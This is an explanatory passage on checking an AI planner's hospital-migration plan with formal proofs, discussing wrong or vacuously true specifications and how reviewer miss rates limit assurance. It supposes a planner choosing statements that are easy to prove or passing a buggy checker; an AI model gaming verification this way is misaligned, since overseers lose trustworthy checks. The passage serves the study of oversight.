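Some steps don't need a reviewer's judgement. In a formal proof, the writer states every claim in an exact language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the checker works correctly, its miss rate for logical errors is close to zero, so a proof of 20,000 lines is about as reliable as one of 20. Training a planner to satisfy the checker is also much safer than training it to satisfy a person, because only a valid proof will pass unless the checker has a bug.

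The risk is then that the planner has proved the wrong thing. If the formal statement wrongly lists the old weights as being in kilograms, the checker will accept a program that copies them unchanged, just as a reviewer working from a wrong specification would.

A statement can also be true for a useless reason. "Every order open in the old system on Sunday is also in the new system" sounds like what the hospital wants, but it is true even of the plan that closes all the orders on Saturday, because no orders are open on Sunday.

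The length limit then applies to the number of statements people have to judge, rather than the number of steps. Suppose 12 statements cover the whole plan, each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer misses 10% of the wrong ones. Assurance is 0.995^12, or about 94%, however many lines the proofs have. If she misses 30%, assurance falls to 83%. Many of the hospital's steps would also need ordinary review, because nobody can state formally what a tired doctor will do with a confusing screen.

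Someone other than the planner should write the statements, since a planner that writes its own could choose ones that are easy to prove. The hospital can also test each statement on a plan it knows is bad. The statement about laboratory orders would fail this test, since it holds even for the plan that loses the orders.
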